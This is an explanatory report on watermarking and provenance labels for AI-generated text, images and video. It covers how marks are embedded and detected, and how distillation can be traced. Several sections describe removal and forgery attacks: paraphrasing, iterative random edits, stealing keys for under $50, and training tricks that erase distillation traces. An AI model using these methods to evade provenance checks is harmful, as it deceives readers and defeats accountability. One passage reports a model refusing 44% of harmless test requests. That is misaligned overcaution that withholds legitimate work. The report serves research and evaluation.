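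Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, according to Nature Asia's summary of the 2024 paper in *Nature*. Some users got watermarked answers and others got unwatermarked ones, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly, which is strong evidence that readers don't mind the watermark. The test did not measure whether the watermark survived after users edited the answers or pasted them into something else.

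*SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that Google's image watermark instead uses one program to add the mark to a finished picture and another to read it, so the method can work with any company's image generator. The mark can also carry a short message, which Google adapts to different models and users. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) lists OpenAI and Nvidia among Google's partners, and Romero's *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026) reports that the detector will cover Apple's models "soon".

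OpenAI released its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. In some older schemes, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer. textGrain limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up. OpenAI found no meaningful loss in its Astra model's benchmark results.

By the end of 2026, three of the largest providers had these arrangements:

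| Provider | Text | Images and other files | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID in images, video and audio | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | textGrain for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, optional for API customers worldwide | Content Credentials and SynthID in images, watermarks in audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations for text, anyone for images and audio |
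| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text in 19 Claude models, worldwide | Content Credentials in supported files | Eligible organisations for text, anyone for files |

Google opened its public detector on 7 October, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or raise false alarms.

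Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models that carry a watermark may not reliably produce it when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly Claude picks words. These schemes add the watermark as the model chooses each word, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that no existing method met all four of the EU's criteria for text watermarks, and recommended research on marks embedded deeper in the model.

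### What editing does to the mark

Changing one token can also weaken the mark on later tokens, because each token's list depends on the tokens before it. In the green-list scheme, a token still counts towards the mark only if both it and the previous token survive. If someone changes 10% of the tokens at random, about 81% of these pairs remain intact (0.9 × 0.9). If they change 25%, only 56% remain. In a scheme that looks back four tokens, all five must survive, and a 25% change leaves only 24% of these groups intact.

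This rough calculation applies those losses to the earlier 200-token passage, assuming the edits are scattered and the replacement words are green half the time.

| Tokens changed | z, looking back one token | z, looking back four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Longer texts make up for some of this. A 1,000-token text with the same share of green tokens starts at z = 9.5, and under the one-token scheme it would still score 5.3 after someone changed a quarter of it. Watermarks should therefore survive better in a long report than in an email.

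Researchers usually test whether a watermark survives by having a second language model rewrite the marked text. *AliMark* (2026), which has a typical design, takes 500 texts from each of two collections and has a model write a watermarked continuation of each text's first sentence. The original human continuations serve as the control. Four paraphrasing programs then rewrite the marked texts, two sentence by sentence and two with more freedom to restructure the whole passage.

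The results below come from different models, texts and detectors, so the rows don't rank the schemes.

| Watermark | Alteration | Detection | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 10% of words | Fell from 92% to 66% | – |
| textGrain, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 25% of words | Fell from 92% to 17% | – |
| *WoE Wrote It?*, on the model OLMoE | Paraphrase by a small model | Fell to 34.9% | Paraphrases kept the meaning |
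| *WoE Wrote It?*, on a DeepSeek model | Paraphrase by a small model | Fell to 57.0% | Paraphrases kept the meaning |
| *SAMark*, on two models | Several kinds of rewriting | Stayed above 72% | Marked text ranked about as well as unmarked text |

OpenAI's figures for textGrain are probably slightly too high, since they come from favourable material. Its detector caught about 80% of unedited 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, but did substantially worse on mathematics. OpenAI warns that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. It also says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID's text version, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for that comparison.

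*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many internal networks. The attacker paraphrased the watermarked text with a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good home computer. This removed much of the watermark but kept most of the meaning. The paper checked that the paraphrases were still usable by measuring their similarity to the originals, on a scale where unrelated text scores 0 and identical text scores 1. They scored 0.63, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. When unwatermarked texts were paraphrased, the detector flagged at most 1.1% of them.

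*SAMark* (2026) does better because it ties the mark to the meaning of sentences instead of particular words. It detected more than 72% of marked texts in every test, at a 1% false positive rate. Other meaning-based marks had performed poorly when individual words were changed. In one blind ranking of quality, SAMark's text placed slightly above unmarked text, which is more likely to be noise than a benefit of watermarking. SAMark is a laboratory scheme, and at a 72% detection rate more than a quarter of rewritten texts would escape.

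Images and sound give a watermark more room than text does, since a photograph has millions of pixels that can change slightly without anyone noticing. Google's SynthID marks are supposed to survive compression, cropping and colour adjustment, which covers what most people do to a picture before posting it. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. Shamshad and colleagues won a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 by erasing 95.7% of the image watermarks with negligible damage to the pictures. For audio, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried 22 kinds of removal attack on nine published watermarks, and none withstood them all. Those tests give little indication of how SynthID would do, but they give reason to doubt that watermarks in images and sound would survive a determined attempt to remove them.

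### Why no mark can be permanent

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the output.

They assume that the attacker can tell whether a candidate output is a good answer to the original request. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the answer good, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

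Suppose the output is a 500-word essay on tides. An enormous number of good ones are possible. The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the essay is still good, and repeats. After enough changes, the essay is close to a random choice from all the good ones and barely depends on the original. A usable detector must rarely flag essays written without the key, or it would accuse too many innocent people, so it will rarely flag this essay either. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or a model as capable as the one that wrote the original.

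Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme, and on image watermarks. It removed every watermark with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve, because better models can more accurately judge whether an answer is still good.

The second assumption is easier to question. A narrow factual question may have very few good answers, which leaves the attacker few ways to change the text. But such text also has little room for a watermark. The first assumption could fail when attackers need the model because they don't understand the subject. Someone who can't understand a legal contract may not notice that one of many small changes reversed a clause.

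The theorem does not rule out weaker watermarks that survive ordinary handling and some editing. An attacker may also need many rounds of changes and checks to remove a watermark, which is a nuisance for one essay and expensive for a million. Many attackers, though, would find it simpler to start with an open-weight model that doesn't watermark its output.

### Forged marks

A forged watermark could do more harm than a missing one, because it could make an innocent person or company look responsible. Someone who learned enough about a developer's secret lists could write a defamatory article that appeared to come from that developer's model.

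In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) showed that this is practical against several published schemes. By studying a watermarked model's answers, they could both forge and remove its watermark, with an average success rate above 80%, for less than $50. They used what they learned about the lists for both attacks, so a watermark that is easy to forge is also likely to be easier to remove.

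The obvious defence is to change keys often or use several at once. But each extra key gives the detector another chance to find a match by accident, so it needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms down.

A watermark can mislead even when nobody has forged it. A translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the original. If a critic had Claude translate a politician's speech and then announced that the speech had tested positive, the critic would be falsely accusing the politician of using AI to write it, even though the detector had correctly found a watermark in the translation.

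### Can an outsider check?

Most of the evidence on the watermarks companies use comes from the companies themselves. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find out whether Claude's text has a watermark. He had no access to Anthropic's detector, so he could only send prompts and study the answers.

SynthID favours certain words after a given run of tokens, so he looked for consistent preferences of this kind. He gave Claude a sentence opening such as "I ate", followed by a long number, and asked it to complete the sentence with one of four fruits. He tested each combination of ten openings and nine numbers many times. If Claude favoured the same fruit after a particular number whatever the opening, a watermark could be the cause.

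A published version of this test detected no watermark in ten set-ups with Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked. Desyatirikov then found a possible reason by experimenting on an open model. SynthID skips the mark when a run of tokens has already appeared. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, a number copied from the prompt gets no mark, and the test is examining unmarked text. He doesn't know whether Anthropic's software works this way.

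He redesigned the test so that Claude had to assemble a 40-digit number itself. How often Fable chose its favourite fruit then varied with the final digit by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, neither of which had a watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than others, which could have produced the pattern. The result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance.

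Two months later Anthropic listed both comparison models as watermarked, so Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's shift had grown from 12 points to 47 on identical prompts, and its preferences now closely matched Fable's, which is fairly convincing evidence of a shared watermark. But Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Anthropic's warning about non-standard settings can't explain this, because Desyatirikov used the defaults. An open model with no watermark shifted by 59 points in the same test, so a large shift alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

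After thousands of queries, a careful researcher could conclude that some models probably had the watermark. Measuring how well it survives paraphrasing would be even harder without the detector. Anthropic offers qualified independent researchers access to its detector, and Desyatirikov has requested it. Keeping the detector from everyone else has a security benefit, because someone who could test each edit would know exactly when they had removed the watermark.

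### Careless users and determined ones

Developers don't claim that watermarks will stop everyone. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" but a building block for better tools. The same year, according to The Decoder, OpenAI said that users could get around its unreleased text watermark "trivially" by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. Anthropic says that if someone rewrites every word, one can question whether the text is still AI-generated.

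The best argument for watermarks is that most people never try to remove them. A spammer who posts a thousand product reviews straight from a chatbot may not bother to paraphrase them, and a student in a hurry may paste in an essay unchanged. A watermark that catches half of these people and causes little trouble for anyone else is worth having.

But it wouldn't have caught many of the people who have broken output restrictions so far. The undressing websites relied on open image models, whose users can leave the watermark out. The fake dating profiles run by Claude sent short chat messages, and text watermarks work worst on short messages. Someone with all the messages from one profile could combine them and test the combined text, but the person being deceived has only one conversation and no access to the detector. The EU's code of practice asks providers to mark text only if it is longer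 than 200 tokens, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

The code also requires providers to forbid users from removing the mark. This output restriction is unusually hard to enforce because successful removal destroys the evidence. A text without a mark could come from a person, an unmarked model, or a customer who broke the rule. Someone who lightly rewrites a chatbot's draft in their own words may also remove the mark by accident.

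### Origin is not misuse

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a particular company's model had probably helped produce something. Anthropic's and OpenAI's text watermarks don't identify the user. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, told 樊 that a watermark can't show how much of a text is AI-generated.

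A watermark can therefore implicate the wrong person. Suppose a school forbids AI-written essays but allows help with English. One student writes her essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, so it carries a strong watermark. Another has Claude write the whole essay, then removes the watermark with a paraphrasing program. In 2024, OpenAI raised a similar concern that watermarking could unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a second language.

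A watermark also doesn't show what somebody did with the text. If the algebra teacher's solutions were watermarked, OpenAI could tell that its model probably wrote the forum page, but not who had copied the page or whether they had trained a model on it. Watermarks in training text can sometimes leave a trace in the new model, however.

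## Experiments on detecting or hindering training on outputs

A developer that watermarks its model's text can sometimes tell that a rival trained on that text by testing only the rival's finished model. The evidence comes from experiments on small models, most of them trained largely on text from a single source. Tests that work without a watermark are less reliable, and no test of a finished model can show how its developer got the text.

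### How a watermark passes into another model

A text watermark makes a model slightly more likely to use certain words after certain others. A second model (the student) that trains on enough of this text picks up some of the same tendencies. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests for these traces of training in language models.

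In one experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. Researchers then trained an older Llama model on several mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples.

The ordinary watermark detector didn't work well on the student's writing because the student had learned the watermark's preferences only for word sequences in its training data. When Sander and colleagues had the student's weights, they instead fed the student watermarked text and checked, at each position, whether its top prediction for the next token was on the green list. When they could only chat with the student, they asked it roughly 10,000 questions and scored only the tokens that followed sequences found in the source model's watermarked text.

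The results are p-values, each giving the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the student had never trained on the watermarked text.

| What the accuser has | Watermarked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and the exact text it trained on | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Chat access and the exact text | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The weights only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
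| Chat access only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows apply to an accuser without logs. Even incomplete logs help a lot, though. When the accuser had the student's weights and 5% of the student's training data was watermarked, the p-value fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ even though only one in twenty of the texts the accuser had collected had been used to train the student.

The test can also falsely flag models that never trained on watermarked text. When Sander and colleagues counted tokens that such models could have copied from a watermarked prompt, the chat version of the test gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. After they excluded those tokens, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds that a model not trained on watermarked text can score too high just because it writes like the source model, unless the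 watermark works one token at a time.

Later experiments found traces of watermarks in other settings. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on about 2,000 worked mathematics solutions and found clear traces of three watermarks, including SynthID, but its tests used both the students' weights and the exact training text. The detector in *WoE Wrote It?* needed only the student's writing. It flagged 79% to 81% of texts by students that had learned from a watermarked model, and 1.3% to 1.4% of texts by control students. In *BitMark* (2025), which tested image generators, the detector recognised 99.7% of pictures from a generator trained on another's watermarked pictures, at a 1% false positive rate, but the two generators had the same design.

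### What weakens the trace

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues trained student models on 200,000 watermarked answers and then tried to remove the traces of the watermark. Pan did the work as an intern at Zhipu, one of the labs that Anthropic later accused of distillation.

Sometimes the student model had no detectable watermark to remove. The trace weakened quickly as the watermark's preferences depended on more of the preceding tokens, because each particular sequence then came up less often in training. When SynthID-Text used the two preceding tokens, a million tokens of the student's writing showed no sign of the watermark. A provider could choose a watermark that uses fewer preceding tokens, but outsiders can work out its pattern more easily.

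When the training text was first run through an ordinary paraphrasing program, a clear trace remained in only two of the five settings that had one. But paraphrasing also lowered the student model's score on a test of open-ended conversation by 15% to 32%, which is enough to deter its use. Two more elaborate methods erased the trace in every setting, one of them with almost no harm to the student model's performance.

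The trace also weakened when the student learned from several watermarked models at once, and the student performed about as well as before. A lab that trains on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini to get the best of each may therefore weaken all three traces by accident.

Further training also weakens the evidence. Sander and colleagues gave a student a second round of training on human writing, and the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That would still be very strong evidence, but a large lab would do far more training.

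### A test with 999 decoys

The strongest test that needs only the suspect's text comes from Meta. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, use a small, unrelated model as a measuring instrument. For any text, they can calculate the direction in which training on it would push this small model's parameters. They do this for the suspect's answers, and for answers that the source model writes under its real secret key and under 999 decoy keys that nobody has used before. After removing the directions common to all models working on the same subject, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely each one matches the suspect:

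p = (1 + D) / 1,000

D is the number of decoy keys that match the suspect model at least as well as the real key does. If D is 0, p is 0.001. A model that was not trained on the outputs would produce that result one time in a thousand, because the real key is no more likely than any decoy to be its best match.

Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 student models for each of three watermark settings. At a 0.1% false positive rate, they detected 79% of the student models when the watermark had the shortest look-back and 45% when it had the longest. The chat test from 2024 detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

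These students had trained only on watermarked text. When at most 10% of the training text was watermarked, the new test did no better than chance, and it needed a 75% share to detect over 90% of students at a 1% false positive rate. A 10% share was enough in the 2024 experiment, but that was 10,000 examples, compared with 190 in this one, so the number of watermarked examples probably matters as well as the share.

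The accuser also has to guess what kind of outputs the suspect trained on. At a 1% false positive rate and with the longest look-back, the test detected 83% of student models when the prompts covered the kind of mathematics they had trained on, 10% when the prompts were school-level word problems, and 4% when the prompts were about code.

Every student model was still detectable at a 5% false positive rate after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers. But when Chang and colleagues trained students on new examples of general reasoning, the share they detected at that rate fell to 3%, which is no better than guessing. An accuser with the students' weights and the original training text could still detect 92% of them.

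Many Chinese labs publish their weights, so an accuser can often use the more powerful tests. It should do so, because a lab's own website may return text from another model. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. Anyone who tested Kimi through such a connection could have found Claude's watermark in text that Claude had written, even if Kimi had not been trained on Claude's outputs.

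### Detection without a watermark

Most of the outputs labs have already collected had no watermark, so an accuser has to look for other similarities. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen et al., 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. Several possible source models answer the same questions, and the method measures the probability that each version of the suspect assigns to those answers. If the probability rose much more for one source's answers than for the others' between the earlier version and the newer one, the suspect was probably trained on that source's outputs. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI.

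The method picked the right source from four candidates for all 19 student models that Rawat and colleagues trained. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have been trained on its outputs. Comparing answers directly was much less reliable. A standard measure of similarity in meaning always identified the source when it was a Llama model but never when it was OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

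Picking the most likely source from several candidate models is easier than deciding whether any of them is the source. Rawat and colleagues tested the harder task by removing the true source from the list and counting how often the method wrongly identified another model as the source. It did so in none of 19 cases when they had set its threshold using other students of the same source, but in five of 19 when that source was new to the method. With only 19 cases, even the first result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of around 15%.

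The test also requires the source model's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own models' reasoning and could run the test on a rival model with published weights, but an independent researcher who sees only summaries couldn't check the result.

Unusual features of a model's style can suggest that it was trained on another model's outputs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models do, and so did four student models after training on o1's answers. Rawat and colleagues also found a smaller but statistically significant difference in three of their nine control models, which were not trained on o1's answers. Statistical significance is therefore weak evidence here unless the sizes of the differences are also compared.

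Some methods of this kind attribute every answer to one of the candidate sources, even when the real source isn't among them. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes this problem in an earlier classifier based on sentence structure, which has no built-in way to reject all the candidates.

When a model names another company as its maker, people often post the output online as evidence that it was trained on that company's models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) happens to include an example in which a DeepSeek model, partway through a maths problem about paintings, apologised and told the user to "please visit OpenAI". DeepSeek might have trained the model on ChatGPT's answers, or the model might have learned from the many ChatGPT conversations people have posted on the web. The slip alone isn't enough to tell which,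 and the false positive rate of this kind of evidence is unknown without a count of how often models that weren't deliberately trained on another model's outputs do the same.

| Test | What the accuser needs | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, longest look-back | Suspect's text, source's key | 65% of students | 1%, by design |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Suspect's text, watermarked model | 79–81% of texts | 1.3–1.4% of texts |
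| *BitMark* | Suspect's images, source's key | 99.7% of images | 1%, by design |
| Rawat and colleagues, familiar source | Probabilities from two versions of the suspect | 13 of 19 students | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, unfamiliar source | The same | 13 of 19 students | 5 of 19 |

### The open web is the main confounder

None of these false positive rates covers the most likely innocent explanation, which is that the suspect model's developer trained on the source model's outputs but got them from somewhere else. Flagging that model counts as a correct detection because it was trained on those outputs. For example, the chatbot built by the stranger who copied the algebra solutions from a forum would carry a real training trace, even though he broke no promise to OpenAI.

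A strong trace makes casual scraping a less likely explanation. If Chang and colleagues' test needs well over 10% of the training examples to carry the watermark, a few forum posts among billions of web pages won't trigger it. Scraped text is more likely to trigger sensitive tests, which can detect a share of 1% or 5%. But even a strong trace doesn't rule out a legitimate source, since anyone can download large collections of other models' answers and fine-tune a model only on those.

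Indirect copying is harder to rule out when there is no watermark. If one lab trains on OpenAI's answers and a second lab trains on the first lab's model, the second lab's model may also resemble OpenAI's. Rawat and colleagues call today's model lineages "heavily entangled". When they tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ both ranked near the top as possible sources. Their results for Alibaba's later QwQ-32B pointed more clearly to R1, released two months earlier. They rightly present these findings as preliminary. Their tests assume a single source and a single final round of training, while a real lab may use many sources and many rounds.

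### Outputs that make bad training data

A provider could also try to make its answers useless to a student. In antidistillation sampling, Savani and colleagues keep a small stand-in for the student and estimate, for every possible next token, whether training on it would make the stand-in better or worse at a task such as mathematics. The source model then chooses its next token using

log p / τ + λ Δ

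where p is the token's normal probability, τ controls how random the choice is, Δ is the estimated harm to the stand-in, and λ sets how much that harm counts. With λ at zero the model writes normally. As λ rises, it increasingly chooses tokens that are plausible but bad to learn from.

The method works on students that differ from the stand-in. The source model could still answer 70% of the test questions correctly while a student trained on its reasoning did worse than one with no training. Making the source model's writing more random could do the same damage only after the source model's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

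Users would notice the odd text, though. At a setting where the source model scored 82%, it reasoned correctly about a girl saving for a wallet but then called her "Stingy Betty" for no reason. At about 71%, its answer to a problem about paintings began with a string of words including "fiber" and "drinks", followed by a remark about OpenAI and then a correct solution. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports the same problem, with reasoning that mixed languages or made no sense even when the final answer was right, and proposes a variant intended to reduce it.

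Other researchers rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to keep everything a human reader would want, and supports this with human judgments and automatic measures. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that student models' scores fell to about 10% on a hard multiple-choice test, close to random guessing, without the source model losing accuracy as it did with antidistillation sampling. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential passages, so that a distiller is less likely to notice them and filter them out.

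The more serious objection is that a capable lab wouldn't stop after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) repeated antidistillation sampling at three strengths and then trained each student further with reinforcement learning, a step it says no earlier study of these defences had included.

| Strength | Source model's loss of accuracy | Harm to the student after reinforcement learning |
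|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost none |
| Mild | 30% | Almost none |
| High | 86% | Lasting |

Even the low setting would probably be too damaging for a provider to use. At the high setting, the harm to the student model lasted, but mainly because the source model had become so bad that nobody would want to copy it. The student in this experiment had only half a billion parameters. The newer rewriting methods might hold up better, but there isn't much reason to expect that until somebody tests them in the same way.

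Altering outputs to hinder training would also hurt people who follow the rules. Anthropic lets customers train classifiers and summarisers on Claude's answers, and text that makes a rival's chatbot worse could make those worse too. A watermark doesn't have this drawback, and the experiments suggest its trace survives reinforcement learning better than the damage from altered outputs does.

### Bessent's watermarks

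In the 21 July interview in which he threatened sanctions, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models". He said officials would be "looking at that in the coming days or week", according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. He named no lab or model and gave no technical evidence.

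He seems to have announced the finding before the government investigated. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the administration "will look into" whether Chinese models were stolen or distilled, and quoted Bessent as saying that sanctions would depend on what it saw. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) also described the investigation as still to come. The next day, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If the government had found OpenAI's watermark, OpenAI would have been the obvious company to ask about it.

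The timing makes a literal reading difficult. Chang and colleagues write that Anthropic's text watermark began with Claude models released in August, and OpenAI released its own in October. Of the three largest providers, only Google was publicly known to watermark text in July. A Chinese model could contain a trace of Gemini, and the newest test can detect Google's watermark, SynthID, in a student model. But in those experiments the student had trained only on watermarked mathematics, and Chang and colleagues didn't publish the test until October.

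Anthropic or OpenAI could have used a secret watermark before announcing one. But Bessent was probably using "watermark" loosely, to mean similarities of style or models that call themselves Claude, which would be much weaker evidence. Finding watermarks in "many" models would also require either a very sensitive test or a lot of watermarked text in each model's training data. His claim could be true, but he gave no way to check it.

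### What such a test could prove

In an American contract suit, the developer has to show that a breach is more likely than not. A properly run test with a p-value of 10⁻⁵ could easily meet that standard for showing that the defendant's model learned from the developer's outputs. Federal judges also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, which favours tests with decoys over an impression that two chatbots sound alike.

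But the developer must also prove that the defendant accepted its terms and got the outputs under them, which requires other evidence, such as access logs. A developer with both logs and a trace would have a much better case than any provider has published so far, especially if the trace appeared in the subjects the suspicious accounts had asked about.

A trace might be most useful early in a lawsuit. If it persuades a judge to let the case proceed, the developer can demand the defendant's training data and code, which would be better evidence than any statistical test. The developer may never get them from a lab in China that ignores the court.

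Officials who impose sanctions don't have to meet a court's standard of proof. They can rely on unpublished intelligence, and judges reviewing their decisions usually defer to them. A positive result from a test with a 1% false positive rate could reasonably support a sanctions decision that already rests on logs and payment records. The result shouldn't be the only basis for a decision, because a lab that trained on a public collection of Claude's answers could also test positive.

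Public accusations don't have to meet any standard of evidence, so the accuser should at least say which model it tested, how it tested it and how often the test wrongly flags other models. It can do this without revealing its secret key. For example, a provider could give an outside laboratory 1,000 sets of sample text, one generated with the real key and the rest with decoy keys. The provider would reveal which set was real only after the laboratory had ranked them by how well they matched the suspect model.

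## Do provenance labels reach the viewer?

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI-made images and videos on five social platforms that had promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled a third of the 516 posts. In a second test in March 2026, the two best platforms labelled two thirds of what Indicator posted, and the worst labelled about one in seven. Since then, the EU and California have required many AI companies to mark what their generators produce, but as of December 2026, neither set of marking rules requires social platforms to show the mark to viewers.

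### How a file carries its history

Content Credentials, the public name of the C2PA standard, attach a signed record to a file. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded town. The provider's software then does four things:

1. It writes a manifest, a short record of what made the file and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a string of characters that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes, and adds the hash to the manifest.
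3. It signs the manifest with a secret key that belongs to the provider.
4. It stores the manifest inside the image file.

A program that later opens the file recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature against the provider's public certificate and looks for that certificate on a list of trusted signers. If these checks pass, the viewer learns who signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. For example, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that a video from OpenAI's generator Sora came with a record that included the words "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

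The signature exposes tampering, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the whole manifest, which leaves an ordinary picture with no sign that it ever had one. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

People can delete a file's provenance record without meaning to. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that Sora's download button kept a video's credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. Anthropic warns that screenshots and format conversion also remove credentials from files made with Claude. Social platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy, since a photograph's metadata can include where someone took it.

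| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Survives | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone saves it in another format | Usually lost, and the old hash no longer matches | Usually survives |
| Someone uploads it to a social platform | Often lost | Usually survives, but the platform has to look for it |

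A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest. The provider keeps a copy in a database and hides a reference number in the picture as a watermark. Anyone with the right software can read the number from a screenshot and look up the manifest. A fingerprint does the same job without altering the picture. It is a compact description of how the picture looks, so it changes little when someone compresses the file, and a program can search the database for the closest match. C2PA calls both methods soft bindings and the hash a hard binding.

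A manifest can be recovered only if the provider stored it and somebody searches for it. A fingerprint search can also return a different picture that looks similar. Recovery helps a viewer scrolling through a feed only if the platform runs the search and displays the result.

### What the platforms showed

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested eight platforms by uploading the same Sora video to each with the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, labeling the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. It put this label in the video's description, which viewers see only if they click through.

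One video is a small sample, but the result was so uniform that bad luck is unlikely to explain it. A platform that removes the manifest could still label the video, since its software could read the manifest first. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Indicator's tests were larger and checked whether a label appeared. For the second, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms as before.

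| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, when Pinterest led with 55%. In October, TikTok labelled only videos from its own built-in generator.

The remaining failures occurred because companies write and read the metadata in different ways. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, maintains an older tag that identifies AI-made files. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that Meta's generator used this tag, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA.

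LinkedIn read C2PA but not the older tag, so it recognised all the files from OpenAI and Google and none from Meta. That accounts for its 67% score if the journalist made about the same number of files with each company's tools. Pinterest also scored 67%. It read both kinds of metadata but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA, so it missed Google's files instead of Meta's.

Instagram apparently read only the older tag, so it missed the files from OpenAI and Google. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta's generator, Instagram also failed to label more than half of its own parent company's images. Four months later Meta's European policy chief wrote that the company had been working on identifying AI-generated content since February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

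IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. This would take little effort and would probably have raised most of these scores, though the device used for uploading also affected whether a label appeared. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results showed companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an interest in that conclusion, but companies that had promised to cooperate for two years could have agreed on which tags to read.

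Both of Indicator's tests were also easier than real life, because the journalist used leading companies' tools and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Someone who wanted to pass off a Sora video as real could have used the version for software developers, which the Post says added neither a visible logo nor Content Credentials. Websites that remove the logo appeared within weeks of Sora's release.

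The audits also don't show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. They all took place before the marking laws came into force in August 2026, and platforms may have improved since.

### Generators that leave no mark

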